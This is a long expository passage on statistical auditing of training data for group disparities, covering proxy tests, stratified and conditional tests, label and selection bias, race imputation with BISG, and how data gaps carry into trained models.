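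Luo (2023), in *Detecting Training Data Biases*, looked for proxies by testing each feature against the protected attribute while controlling for all the other features. Of the three tests Luo compared on simulated data, the graphical lasso worked best. It estimates the direct relations between all columns together and sets weak ones to zero. However, controlling for all the other features can hide proxies from an auditor. If a file contains both a postcode and the name of the nearest branch, each may reveal ethnicity, yet either can look harmless once the test controls for the other. A model can use both, so the auditor should also keep the scores calculated without controls.

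### Thin strata

An auditor may want to control for product, income, age and occupation together, but the strata then become very small. A stratum contributes nothing to the CMH test if everyone in it belongs to the same group or received the same decision. If an auditor divided the 1,000 loan applicants at random into 500 pairs, only about 24% of the pairs would contain both groups and both decisions. A non-significant result could then simply mean that most of the data had contributed nothing to the test.

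Small strata are less of a problem for the CMH test than for the sum of separate chi-squared values. According to SAS, the sum needs a large sample in every stratum, while the CMH test needs only a large sample overall. The Mantel–Fleiss criterion is a guideline for checking whether the overall sample is large enough. The expected number of approvals in one group should be at least 5 above the lowest number possible, and at least 5 below the highest, given each stratum's totals.

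Conditional mutual information errs in the opposite direction, because chance inflates it, just as it inflates the scores of columns with many categories. With 1,000 applicants in 50 strata, the average score would be roughly 0.036 bits even if decisions were unrelated to group. An auditor might then believe that controlling for the other factors had strengthened the association. The shuffling check works here too, as long as the auditor shuffles the decisions within each stratum.

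Wider strata solve these problems but control less fully for the other factor. If an auditor divides income into only two bands, one group may still earn less than the other within each band, and the effect of that difference will appear in the test as an effect of group membership.

### FairTest's search for affected subgroups

A conditional test works only if someone thinks of the right factor. Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) built *FairTest*, an early tool that searches for affected subgroups automatically. They designed it for developers checking the outputs of their own software, but also ran it on the Adult census data and the Berkeley admissions records.

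In FairTest, the user specifies which columns are protected attributes, which column holds the outcome, and which contextual attributes, such as state or occupation, the tool may use to define subgroups. The user can also name an explanatory attribute, a factor on which they consider it acceptable to treat people differently. The tool then measures associations only among people who share the same value of that attribute.

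FairTest sets aside part of the data for testing and searches the rest. It tries splitting people by each contextual attribute and keeps the split whose subgroups have the strongest average association between the protected attribute and the outcome. It then repeats this within each subgroup. By default, it makes at most five levels of splits and no subgroup smaller than 100 people.

The search favours subgroups with large gaps, some of which will be due to chance. FairTest therefore measures every gap again on the data it set aside and corrects for the number of tests. It reports a subgroup only if the association there is stronger than in the larger groups that contain it.

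In one trial, Tramèr and colleagues simulated a pricing scheme like one that the Wall Street Journal had uncovered at Staples, an office-supplies retailer. Customers within 20 miles of a competitor's store got a discount. Using US census data, the researchers found that about 6% of people nationwide paid the higher price, both among those earning less than $50,000 and among those earning more. Among white Californians, however, 8% of lower earners paid it, compared with 4% of higher earners. Among black men in New York, the figures were 4% and 1%. The scheme did not use income, but lower earners in these groups were more likely to live over 20 miles from a competitor's store.

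The researchers also planted ten gaps in a simulated population of about a million people. FairTest found strong gaps that affected only a few hundred people and raised no false alarms, but it often missed weak gaps in small subgroups.

The search adds one attribute at a time, so it can miss attributes that matter only in combination, as one-feature proxy scores do. If a lender favoured group A for car loans at its northern branch and home loans at its southern branch, and group B for the other loans, neither branch nor loan type alone would show a gap. The search might then stop before it tried the two together.

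Later researchers have used explanatory factors in other ways. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that chooses which features a model may use by testing them conditionally on factors that the user accepts. The method tests features in batches to save time. Dutta and colleagues questioned whether controlling for a factor really separates acceptable differences from unacceptable ones.

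### Which factors an auditor may control for

A causal diagram makes the disagreement easier to see. Each arrow means that one thing influences another:

Group → Product → Decision

Group → Decision

The upper line represents an indirect route, in which group membership affects which product people apply for, and the product affects their chance of approval. The lower line represents a direct route, such as a loan officer's dislike of members of group A. Controlling for product removes the indirect route and leaves only the direct one. In the loan file, no association between group and approval remains after controlling for product, which suggests that loan officers treated the two groups alike within each product.

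Those who favour controlling for other factors argue that some differences are legitimate and that ignoring them leads to false accusations. Žliobaitė defines a fair model as one in which differences between groups are no larger than other characteristics justify. Dutta and colleagues give the example of firefighters, who must be strong enough to carry people out of a burning building. An employer that equalised hiring rates by giving less weight to strength could end up with firefighters who can't do the job. Bickel and colleagues pointed out that regulators who relied on Berkeley's overall figures would have felt justified in withholding research funds, even though most departments had treated women fairly. Losing the funds would have hurt women students too.

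A factor that is controlled for may itself result from discrimination. Staff might have steered members of group A to product 2 even when they qualified for product 1. The counts would be the same as if the applicants had chosen product 2 themselves, and controlling for product would hide the steering. Redlining raises the same difficulty, because a test that controls for neighbourhood will show no difference between groups if the bank treats everyone within a neighbourhood alike.

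Bickel and colleagues recognised this limit in their study. They concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, but that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards more crowded, less well-funded fields. Many of the departments that were easier to enter required mathematics, which fewer women had been able to study. Controlling for department was a reasonable way to judge the committees, but it couldn't show whether women had an equal chance of a graduate education.

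For training data, it makes sense to report the gap both with and without the control. The controlled gap helps locate the problem. If it disappears within products, the next thing to examine is how people came to apply for each one. The overall gap still matters because a model can reproduce it whatever the explanation. An auditor should be especially careful with factors that the lender decides, such as the product its staff recommend, because controlling for them can excuse the lender's own conduct. Whether the law accepts a particular justification is a separate question.

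### How a control can create a gap

Controlling for a factor can also produce an association when group membership doesn't influence the decision. For example, a lender might have 500 applicants in each group. Half of each group have strong finances, but the file doesn't record this. The lender approves 80% of applicants with strong finances and 40% of the rest, whatever their group, so it approves 60% of each group.

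Before the decision, staff offer product 1 to everyone in group B, but only to members of group A with strong finances. The approval rates by product are then:

| Product | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Product 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Product 2 | 100 of 250 (40%) | None applied |
| Both | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

Within product 1, chi-squared is 30 and the lender appears to favour group A. The gap exists only because staff held group A to a stricter standard for product 1, so the group A applicants who got it had better finances than group B's applicants. An auditor who trusted the result after controlling for product would accuse the lender of favouring group A, even though its staff had treated group A worse.

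Statisticians call a factor like product in this example a collider, because two arrows point to it, one from group and one from finances. Controlling for it creates an association between group and finances, even though they were unrelated. This is a reason not to control for every available column.

### Separating exempt from non-exempt gaps

Dutta and colleagues tried to measure how much of a gap critical features explain. Critical features are their term for factors that a decision must take into account, such as strength for firefighters. They call the explained part of the gap exempt and the rest non-exempt. They wrote mainly about the outputs of trained models, but the same calculations work on recorded decisions.

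Their method uses partial information decomposition, which divides up what the decision and the critical feature together reveal about a person's group. Some information is unique to the decision, some is unique to the critical feature, and some is redundant, meaning that either one reveals it. The remainder is synergistic, meaning that it appears only when someone looks at both together. The ordinary measures are sums of these parts:

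Information gain = unique to the decision + redundant

Conditional mutual information = unique to the decision + synergistic

To find the unique part, the method considers every possible dataset with the same table of group against decision and the same table of group against critical feature. The unique information is the lowest conditional mutual information among them. The results for the three invented examples, in bits, are:

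| Example and critical feature | Unique to the decision | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan file, with product | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Opposite gaps, with branch | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Unrecorded finances, with product | 0 | 0 | 0.023 |

Dutta and colleagues treat redundant information as exempt and information unique to the decision as non-exempt. The whole gap in the original loan file is therefore exempt if the auditor accepts product as a critical feature, but the auditor can't decide whether to accept it by arithmetic.

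In both of the other examples, conditional mutual information indicates discrimination and the unique information does not. The results are the same even though the branches really do treat the groups differently, whereas the gap within product 1 comes only from the way staff assigned products. Dutta and colleagues recommend the unique information for auditors who most want to avoid false accusations, because it is always zero when group membership has no influence on the decision, but it misses hidden gaps like those at the branches.

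Not every use of a critical feature is exempt. In another of the researchers' examples, a coding-test score reflects both ability and gender, and an aptitude score reflects ability alone. A model that subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score is left with gender. Gender affects the result only through the coding test, which is a critical feature, but they still count the disparity as non-exempt because the model needed both scores to isolate gender.

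They also propose a fuller measure that handles all of their examples correctly. It uses a causal definition, under which a decision is free of disparity only if changing a person's group, while keeping all unrelated background factors the same, would never change the result. Calculating it requires a complete causal model, including the influence of unrecorded factors. The researchers had such a model for artificial data, but an auditor working from a lender's file will almost never have one.

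No measure based on the recorded data alone can replace it. Dutta and colleagues proved that no such measure can meet all six of the conditions they consider desirable, using two situations that produce identical records. In both, an employer shows a job advertisement to men with high coding-test scores and women with low ones. If the test is accurate, skilled women don't see the advertisement. If a fault in the test reverses women's scores, the employer is correcting for the fault and every skilled applicant sees it. The recorded sex, score and decision are the same in both situations, so no calculation on them can reveal whether sex affects a skilled person's chances. The example is contrived, but an ordinary missing column can also mislead a test, as the lender with unrecorded finances shows.

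*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) applies the decomposition to a model's predictions and the true outcomes. If the two together contain any information about a person's group, at least one of three common kinds of fairness must fail: equal predictions across groups overall, equal predictions across groups among people with the same outcome, or equal outcomes across groups among people with the same prediction. An association between group and outcome is enough, so an auditor who finds a real gap in the outcomes knows that no model can satisfy all three.

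### Evidence about causes

An auditor who wants to learn whether group membership influences decisions needs information about how people made them. One way to get it is to send a lender pairs of loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's group. If the lender treats the two applications in a pair differently, group membership, or something that signals it, has influenced the decision.

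Such experiments can miss indirect routes to discrimination. Tramèr and colleagues note that made-up customers who differed only in income would not have exposed Staples's pricing, because the price depended on location. Similarly, paired applications for product 2 would not reveal that staff had steered people towards it. To check for steering, the lender could send pairs of testers to ask for the same loan and compare which product staff offer them. Even this would test only current staff, who may behave differently from the people whose decisions are in the training data.

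## How faulty labels, samples and group records distort the results

An auditor who runs these tests assumes that the data correctly records who applied, which group each person belongs to and what happened to them. Mistakes in any of these records can make a gap appear where none exists or hide a real one. A small p-value doesn't rule out such mistakes, because it only indicates that chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The auditor usually needs evidence from outside the data to find them.

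### Records that come from uneven checks

Suppose a benefits agency has two groups of 10,000 claimants, A and B, and 5% of each group break the rules. Inspectors check a random 20% of group A and a random 5% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual rule-breakers | 500 | 500 |
| People inspected | 2,000 | 500 |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded cases as a share of claimants | 1% | 0.25% |
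| Recorded cases as a share of inspections | 5% | 5% |

The two groups behave identically, and among inspected people chi-squared for group against label is zero. But if the agency's file labels everyone without a recorded case as compliant, chi-squared for the whole file is 45, with a p-value of about two in 100 billion. The file then wrongly labels 400 people in group A and 475 in group B as compliant, because they broke the rules undetected.

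*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcome becomes known. Lenders face this problem because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. The Dutch government also over-inspected some groups when it checked student grants.

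Comparing only the inspected people works in this example because the inspectors chose them at random. If they had checked members of group B only after a tip-off, perhaps 15% of those 500 people would have been rule-breakers, and group B would have looked three times as dishonest as group A.

The best check is to inspect a random sample from each group. With 500 people from each, the auditor would expect about 25 cases per group, and the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±2.7 percentage points. That is wide compared with a rate of 5%, but narrow enough to easily rule out the fourfold difference in the agency's file.

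The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small random sample of tax returns every year, in addition to those it selects as suspicious. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport across the population. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the difference was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants who underreported similar amounts.

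### How past checks steer later ones

A model trained on the benefits agency's file would predict more rule-breaking in group A. If the agency then divided its inspections in proportion to recorded cases, group A would get 80% of them, as before. Since the groups break the rules equally often, group A would again account for about 80% of new cases, and the model's prediction would look correct.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this process using an urn of balls that stand for past incidents, red for one area and black for another. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends a police officer to the area that ball represents. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Areas with more recorded incidents therefore get more visits, which produce more records.

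When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, not necessarily half, that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With 100 red balls and 25 black, matching the agency's recorded cases, the final share of red would most likely be between 73% and 87%. More data doesn't correct the error, because the process never compares the areas on equal terms.

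Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. If officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the process eventually sends every officer to the second area. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, starting from 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but the simulation eventually sent them all there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

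Their remedy is to give less weight to incidents from places that officers visit often. If police spend 90% of their days in one area, the model should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there. The benefits agency could instead divide each group's recorded cases by its inspection rate:

Group A: 100 / 0.20 = 500

Group B: 25 / 0.05 = 500

The adjusted counts are equal, as they should be. The auditor shouldn't put them into a chi-squared test as if they were 1,000 observed cases, because only 125 people were caught. The adjustment fails if inspectors follow up suspicions within a group, or if they are better at finding violations in one group than in the other. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work when discovered crime doesn't match true crime.

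Some random checks are therefore worth keeping even after a model starts choosing which cases to investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker argue in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) that an insurer that investigates only the claims with the highest predicted risk may never learn the true probabilities of fraud. They propose making the choice of claims partly random.

### Labels that hide a difference in need

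Label bias is a systematic difference between groups in how accurately the label records what it is meant to record. Uneven inspections create a false gap between groups, but other kinds of label bias can hide a real one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients in group A are seriously ill, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group B. If 60% of the ill patients in group A and 90% in group B get expensive treatment, the data will contain 180 high-spending patients in each group. The chi-squared statistic is zero when comparing the groups by spending, but 27 when comparing them by illness.

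In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found a similar problem in a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program, which did not use race, predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that people who cost more are sicker. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

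Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20), but their average yearly costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 compared with $7,540). Among patients with the same number of illnesses, costs were $1,801 a year lower for Black patients, which may reflect poorer access to care, less trust in doctors or worse treatment by them. An auditor who tested the cost label against race would still have concluded that it slightly favoured Black patients, because higher costs made a patient more likely to get help.

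The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it reproduced this difference. At the score that automatically identified patients for the extra care, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the share of Black patients among those identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional check of whether a label is reliable and well measured.

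An auditor can look for hidden gaps by repeating the tests with a second label for the same thing. Comparing the original label among people with the same value of the second label also helps, as when the researchers compared costs among equally ill patients. The researchers also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses.

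The second label, a count of diagnoses, could also understate need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded illnesses as well as lower costs. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. These showed that, at the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes and hypertension.

Changing the label can even reverse a gap. Elzayn and colleagues used the random tax audits to simulate different ways of choosing Earned Income Tax Credit claimants for audit. Black claimants had the higher audit rate when the simulation selected people likely to have overclaimed the most in credits, but the lower rate when it selected those who underreported the most tax in total, including tax on hidden business income. Both labels measure a form of non-compliance, so an auditor of the data would have to ask which one the agency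 should pursue.

Even mild label bias can have a large effect that is hard to see in the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed the label from high income to low income for 20% of the high-earning women in the Adult census training data. When they tested the resulting model on unaltered records, the share of high earners it correctly identified was 21 percentage points lower for women than for men, compared with 8 points lower without the label change. In the training data, the change would lower women's recorded rate of high income only from 11.4% to 9.1%, against 31.3% for men, so an auditor comparing the groups' rates would have little reason to suspect that labels had been changed.

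Changing 20% of the labels made a statistically significant difference in only four of the eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second label. The auditor trains a model on the recorded labels and checks whether it separates good outcomes from bad ones less accurately in the disadvantaged group. This check tends to reveal randomly altered labels, because they are harder to predict, but it may miss a consistent bias, such as lower spending on every patient in a group.

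### People missing from the file

A file of applications leaves out anyone who gave up before applying. Suppose 600 people from each group ask a lender about a loan. All 600 in group B apply, and the lender approves 300. Staff talk 200 members of group A out of applying and keep no record of them. The other 400 apply, and the lender approves 200. The file shows an approval rate of 50% for both groups, so chi-squared is zero. Among everyone who asked, the rates are 33% for group A and 50% for group B, and chi-squared is 34.

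If staff discouraged only people with weak finances, group A's recorded approval rate could even be higher than group B's, as it was for product 1 at the lender with unrecorded finances.

Missing people distort the results less when they are missing at random. Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from the Adult training records, and the model's gap in identifying high earners rose only from 8 to 9 points. Random losses make estimates less precise but leave the rates roughly the same, so the reason people are missing matters more to an auditor than the number missing.

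To check, the auditor can compare the applicants with an independent count of the people who might have applied, such as a log of enquiries or the population of the area that a branch serves. A large shortfall in one group is a reason to investigate whether staff discouraged people from applying, though it doesn't prove that they did. Population figures can be incomplete too. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the US census often undercounts minority groups.

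People can also be left out of a test because nobody has recorded their group yet. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) compared health disparities measured before and after patients' race records were complete. The delay changed the measured disparities, and the size and direction of the error varied between groups, health outcomes and places. Estimating the missing records from names and addresses did not reliably solve the problem.

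### Estimating group membership from surnames and addresses

US lenders generally may not ask about race or ethnicity except for mortgages, so auditors of other loans often have to use imputed group membership, meaning a protected attribute estimated from other data. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines how common a surname is in each group with where members of each group live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

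P(group given surname and area) = P(group given surname) × P(area given group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 80% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 20% to group B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in every 10,000 members of group A and four in every 10,000 members of group B. Multiplying the surname shares by these rates gives equal weights for the two groups (0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4), so the neighbourhood lowers the probability of group A from 80% to 50%. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives a real example, in which someone called Diaz in the ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

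The formula assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each group. This isn't quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The method also needs tables of surnames by group, which few countries publish. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces these tables with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. It reports accuracy similar to the standard method's.

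*STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% for BISG among Florida voters when each voter is assigned to a single group. Assigning everyone to their most probable group also tends to undercount minorities. In Chasalow and colleagues' analysis of Florida voters, this method overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities instead reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points, with both shares slightly too low. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* also recommends weighting people by their probabilities. Many analysts still use the single most probable group, as *Trends in medical debt in the United States* did with credit records.

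Estimating group membership also distorts the screening of features for proxies. BISG uses address to estimate ethnicity, so postcode will be associated with the estimate even if it has little connection with people's actual ethnicity. Other features usually have a weaker association with estimated ethnicity than with actual ethnicity, so Sharma lowers the proxy threshold when membership is estimated.

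### How random errors shrink a gap

Suppose a lending file has 500 people in each group, with approval rates of 35% in group A and 50% in group B. The method used to estimate group membership misclassifies 20% of each group, with the same error rate among approved and rejected applicants. Recorded group A then consists of 400 real members, of whom 140 were approved, and 100 members of group B, of whom 50 were approved. Its approval rate is 190 / 500, or 38%. Recorded group B has 235 approvals, or 47%.

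| | True groups | Estimated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 35% | 38% |
| Group B approved | 50% | 47% |
| Gap in percentage points | 15 | 9 |
| Chi-squared | 23.0 | 8.3 |

The measured gap is 60% of the true one. Chi-squared is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 36% of its true value. To get the same chi-squared as with correct records, the auditor would need nearly three times as many people.

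Chasalow and colleagues derive the general rule for two groups, provided that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same group and area:

Measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of recorded group A who belong to B − share of recorded group B who belong to A)

In the example, the factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. It can be much smaller when one group is a small minority. Suppose a file of 10,000 people contains 500 members of group A, and the method classifies 95% of each group correctly. It records 475 members of group A and 475 members of group B as group A. Half the people recorded in group A don't belong to it, so a 15-point gap shrinks to about 7.5 points. Xin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for regression analysis, where misclassification can pull the estimates for minority groups towards the majority's even when overall accuracy is high.

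### How errors related to the outcome can bias a gap either way

The estimated gap can also be too large. According to *STRATA*, earlier research found that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities as white when they live in affluent neighbourhoods. These people are probably more likely than average to get a loan, so counting them as white lowers the minority group's recorded approval rate.

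The next table returns to the file of 500 people in each group. The method now puts 100 members of group A in group B and makes no other mistakes. The result depends on how many of those 100 people the lender approved:

| Approved among the 100 | Recorded group A | Recorded group B | Measured gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0 |
| 35 | 35.0% | 47.5% | 12.5 |
| 60 | 28.8% | 51.7% | 22.9 |

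The true gap is 15 points in every row, and every row has the same number of errors. In the middle row, the errors are unrelated to the decision, and the measured gap shrinks slightly. In one of the other rows the measured gap disappears, and in the other it grows by half.

Estimating race with BISG can overstate or understate racial disparities. Xin and colleagues describe two studies of US mortgages in which it overstated them compared with self-reported race, and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. They also linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to local car insurance premiums, and found that using estimated race could make disparities look smaller or larger.

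To deal with this uncertainty, Elzayn and colleagues estimated the racial gap in the tax audit study in two ways. The first method counts each taxpayer as partly Black and partly non-Black, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. It gives a gap of 0.81 percentage points, which is too low if Black taxpayers have a higher audit rate than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability. It gives a gap of 1.34 points, which is too high if audit rates rise with the probability even among people of the same race.

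To test both conditions, the researchers matched tax records to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Both conditions held, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates. The researchers could match only 47% of the records, and voters in one state may not represent the whole country. However, data from six other states gave similar results.

### Validating the group records

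An auditor can run a smaller version of the same check by asking a random sample of people to report their own group. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, surveyed patients and their caregivers in person and compared the answers with hospital records. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* compared health records with Census Bureau data for 5.86 million patients. Such a comparison is useful even when ethnicity was recorded rather than estimated, because staff may have guessed it or entered it wrongly.

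The auditor should count the errors separately for approved and refused applicants. If the error rates are about the same, the auditor can reverse the rule for random errors. In the file with 20% misclassification, dividing the measured gap of 9 points by 0.6 gives the true gap of 15. The gap's 95% interval must also be divided by 0.6, which widens it from 3–15 points to 5–25, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) warns that ordinary intervals leave out the uncertainty in estimated race.

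If the error rates differ between approved and refused applicants, dividing by a single number won't work. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction for errors related to the outcome. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers treated applicants worse for having a distinctively ethnic surname.

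### Coarse categories and rounded counts

Correctly recorded groups can still be too broad to show a disparity. Suppose a lender's category "other" combines 100 people from one community, 20 of them approved, with 300 from another, 180 of them approved. The category's approval rate is 50%. If the lender also approved 300 of 600 applicants in the majority group, chi-squared for the two recorded groups is zero. Separating the communities gives approval rates of 20% and 60%, compared with the majority's 50%, and chi-squared for the three groups is 48.

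*The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* reports that poor ethnicity data in Scottish health records masked a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers. It also cites a study that found datasets had misclassified over 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. BISG can't fix these errors, because it sorts people into a few broad categories and, according to *STRATA*, almost never predicts "other".

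The auditor should therefore ask for the most detailed group codes available and look at each group's rate before merging any groups. If the file has only broad categories, the self-report survey can include narrower ones. Small groups will produce wide intervals, but that is better than treating an average of two different communities as evidence about both.

Organisations sometimes round small counts to protect people's privacy, which can also distort the test. Raghavan and Kim's small firm hired three of ten men and two of ten women. Rounding every count to the nearest five changes this to five of ten men and none of ten women. The p-value from Fisher's exact test falls from 1 to 0.03, so rounding alone makes the result significant. Leaving out small counts altogether causes a different problem because it mostly removes people from small groups.

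The simplest solution is for the organisation to run the test on the original counts and give the auditor only the result. Otherwise, the auditor can work out how far rounding could have changed the result. If the counts in the original loan table had been rounded to the nearest five, each could be off by up to two, and chi-squared could be anywhere from about 19.5 to 24.4. The conclusion would be the same throughout that range. For the small firm, the possible results run from no evidence of a gap to a significant one, so the auditor can't tell from the rounded table whether the gap is significant.

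## What a result on the data says about the trained model

Gaps between groups in a model's results may differ from those in its training data, even when the data's labels, samples and group records are accurate. A model trained on data with no gap in outcomes can make far more mistakes about one group than the other, and a small gap in the data can become a very large one in the model. In most experiments, larger gaps in the data go with larger gaps in the model, but there are exceptions, so an auditor has to test the model as well.

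### Equal outcomes but unequal errors

Suppose a lender's file contains 500 past borrowers from each of two groups, A and B, and the label records whether they repaid. In both groups 250 people repaid, so chi-squared for group against label is zero. The only feature is a credit rating, high or low. It correctly indicates repayment for 90% of group B but only 60% of group A, perhaps because members of group A have shorter credit histories. A model trained on this file approves everyone with a high rating.

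| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who repaid | 150 of 250 (60%) | 225 of 250 (90%) |
| Approved among those who defaulted | 100 of 250 (40%) | 25 of 250 (10%) |
| Approved overall | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

The model refuses 40% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 10% of those in group B, a difference with a chi-squared value of 60. The proxy tests would have missed this problem too, because half of each group has a high rating, so the rating is unrelated to group membership. Deleting the group column would not change the refusal rates.

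The first row of the table is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate. An auditor can get some warning of unequal rates before training by scoring each feature against the label within each group. Here, the information gain between rating and repayment is 0.53 bits in group B and only 0.03 bits in group A. This check covers only errors that originate in the data. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), a study of systems that recognise facial expressions, notes that a model's design or training can also introduce unequal errors.

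### How a cut-off can enlarge a small gap

In another file, 225 of 500 borrowers in group A repaid (45%), and 275 of 500 in group B did (55%). The gap is statistically significant, with a chi-squared of 10, but it looks modest. The impact ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the information gain is 0.007 bits.

Suppose a model's only input is group membership. It correctly estimates a 45% chance of repayment for everyone in group A and 55% for everyone in group B. If the lender approves anyone with a chance of at least 50%, it refuses all of group A and accepts all of group B. A 10-point gap in repayment rates has become a 100-point gap in approval rates. These decisions are right for 55% of people, and no other rule based on group membership alone would do better.

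The size of the gap depends on the cut-off. At 40% the lender would approve everyone, and at 60% it would refuse everyone, so in both cases the groups would have equal approval rates. An auditor who tests the data before training may not know which cut-off the lender will choose.

Real models use more features, so the effect is usually smaller. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2025), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, estimated how likely law students were to pass the bar exam. The average estimate was 19.2 points higher for white students than for others. Turning these estimates into yes-or-no predictions with a 50% cut-off widened the gap to 22.8 points. On the Adult census data, the cut-off only changed the gap between men and women from 18.0 to 17.6 points.

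*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a larger increase on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by US defendants. The impact ratio between racial groups was 0.48 in the data. Logistic regression, a model that estimates probabilities from a weighted sum of the features, amplified the disparity by about 21%.

### How well scores on the data predict the model's results

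Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting*, tested whether an auditor could identify the attributes that lead to unequal results before training a model. They hypothesized that if an attribute divides people into groups and is strongly associated with the label, a model trained on the data will perform differently for those groups.

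They measured association with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares every pair of people in the file. A function called a kernel converts the difference between two people's values into a measure of similarity. The score is high if people who are similar on the feature also tend to have similar labels:

HSIC = trace(K_x H K_y H) / (n − 1)²

K_x and K_y are tables of how similar each pair of the n people is, K_x for the feature and K_y for the label. H subtracts the row and column averages, and the trace adds up the products of matching entries. The score was then rescaled to compare features measured in different units.

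The method can detect curved relationships in numeric features, but it adds no new information for two yes-or-no columns. With the simplest kernel, its rescaled score is almost exactly phi squared, which is 0.022 for the original loan table.

For an attribute with several categories, Pelegrina and colleagues compared the people in each category with everyone else and kept the highest score. They called an attribute sensitive if its score was at least the median for all features in the dataset.

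| Dataset and label | Median score | Attributes above it | Usual protected attributes below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | 0.0642 | Marital status, relationship | Age, race, sex |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.0390 | Race, age | Sex |
| Law school, passing the bar exam | 0.0635 | Race | Sex |
| Taiwanese credit cards, default | 0.2789 | None | Sex, education, marital status |

The third column leaves out features such as capital gains, which also scored highly but do not describe a group the researchers were concerned about.

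Pelegrina and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and tested it on records held back from training. For each attribute, they compared the groups' true positive rates, false positive rates, the two combined, and overall accuracy. On all four datasets, attributes with higher scores tended to have larger differences between groups. On COMPAS, the relationship was nearly linear for most of the measures.

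Their later paper, *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features* (2024), acknowledges that the first method could not detect combinations of features. The new method scores every possible set of features against the label, then scores each feature by the average amount it adds to a set. Its ranking of attributes closely matched the ranking by accuracy gap, with a Spearman correlation of about 1 on COMPAS and 0.94 on Adult.

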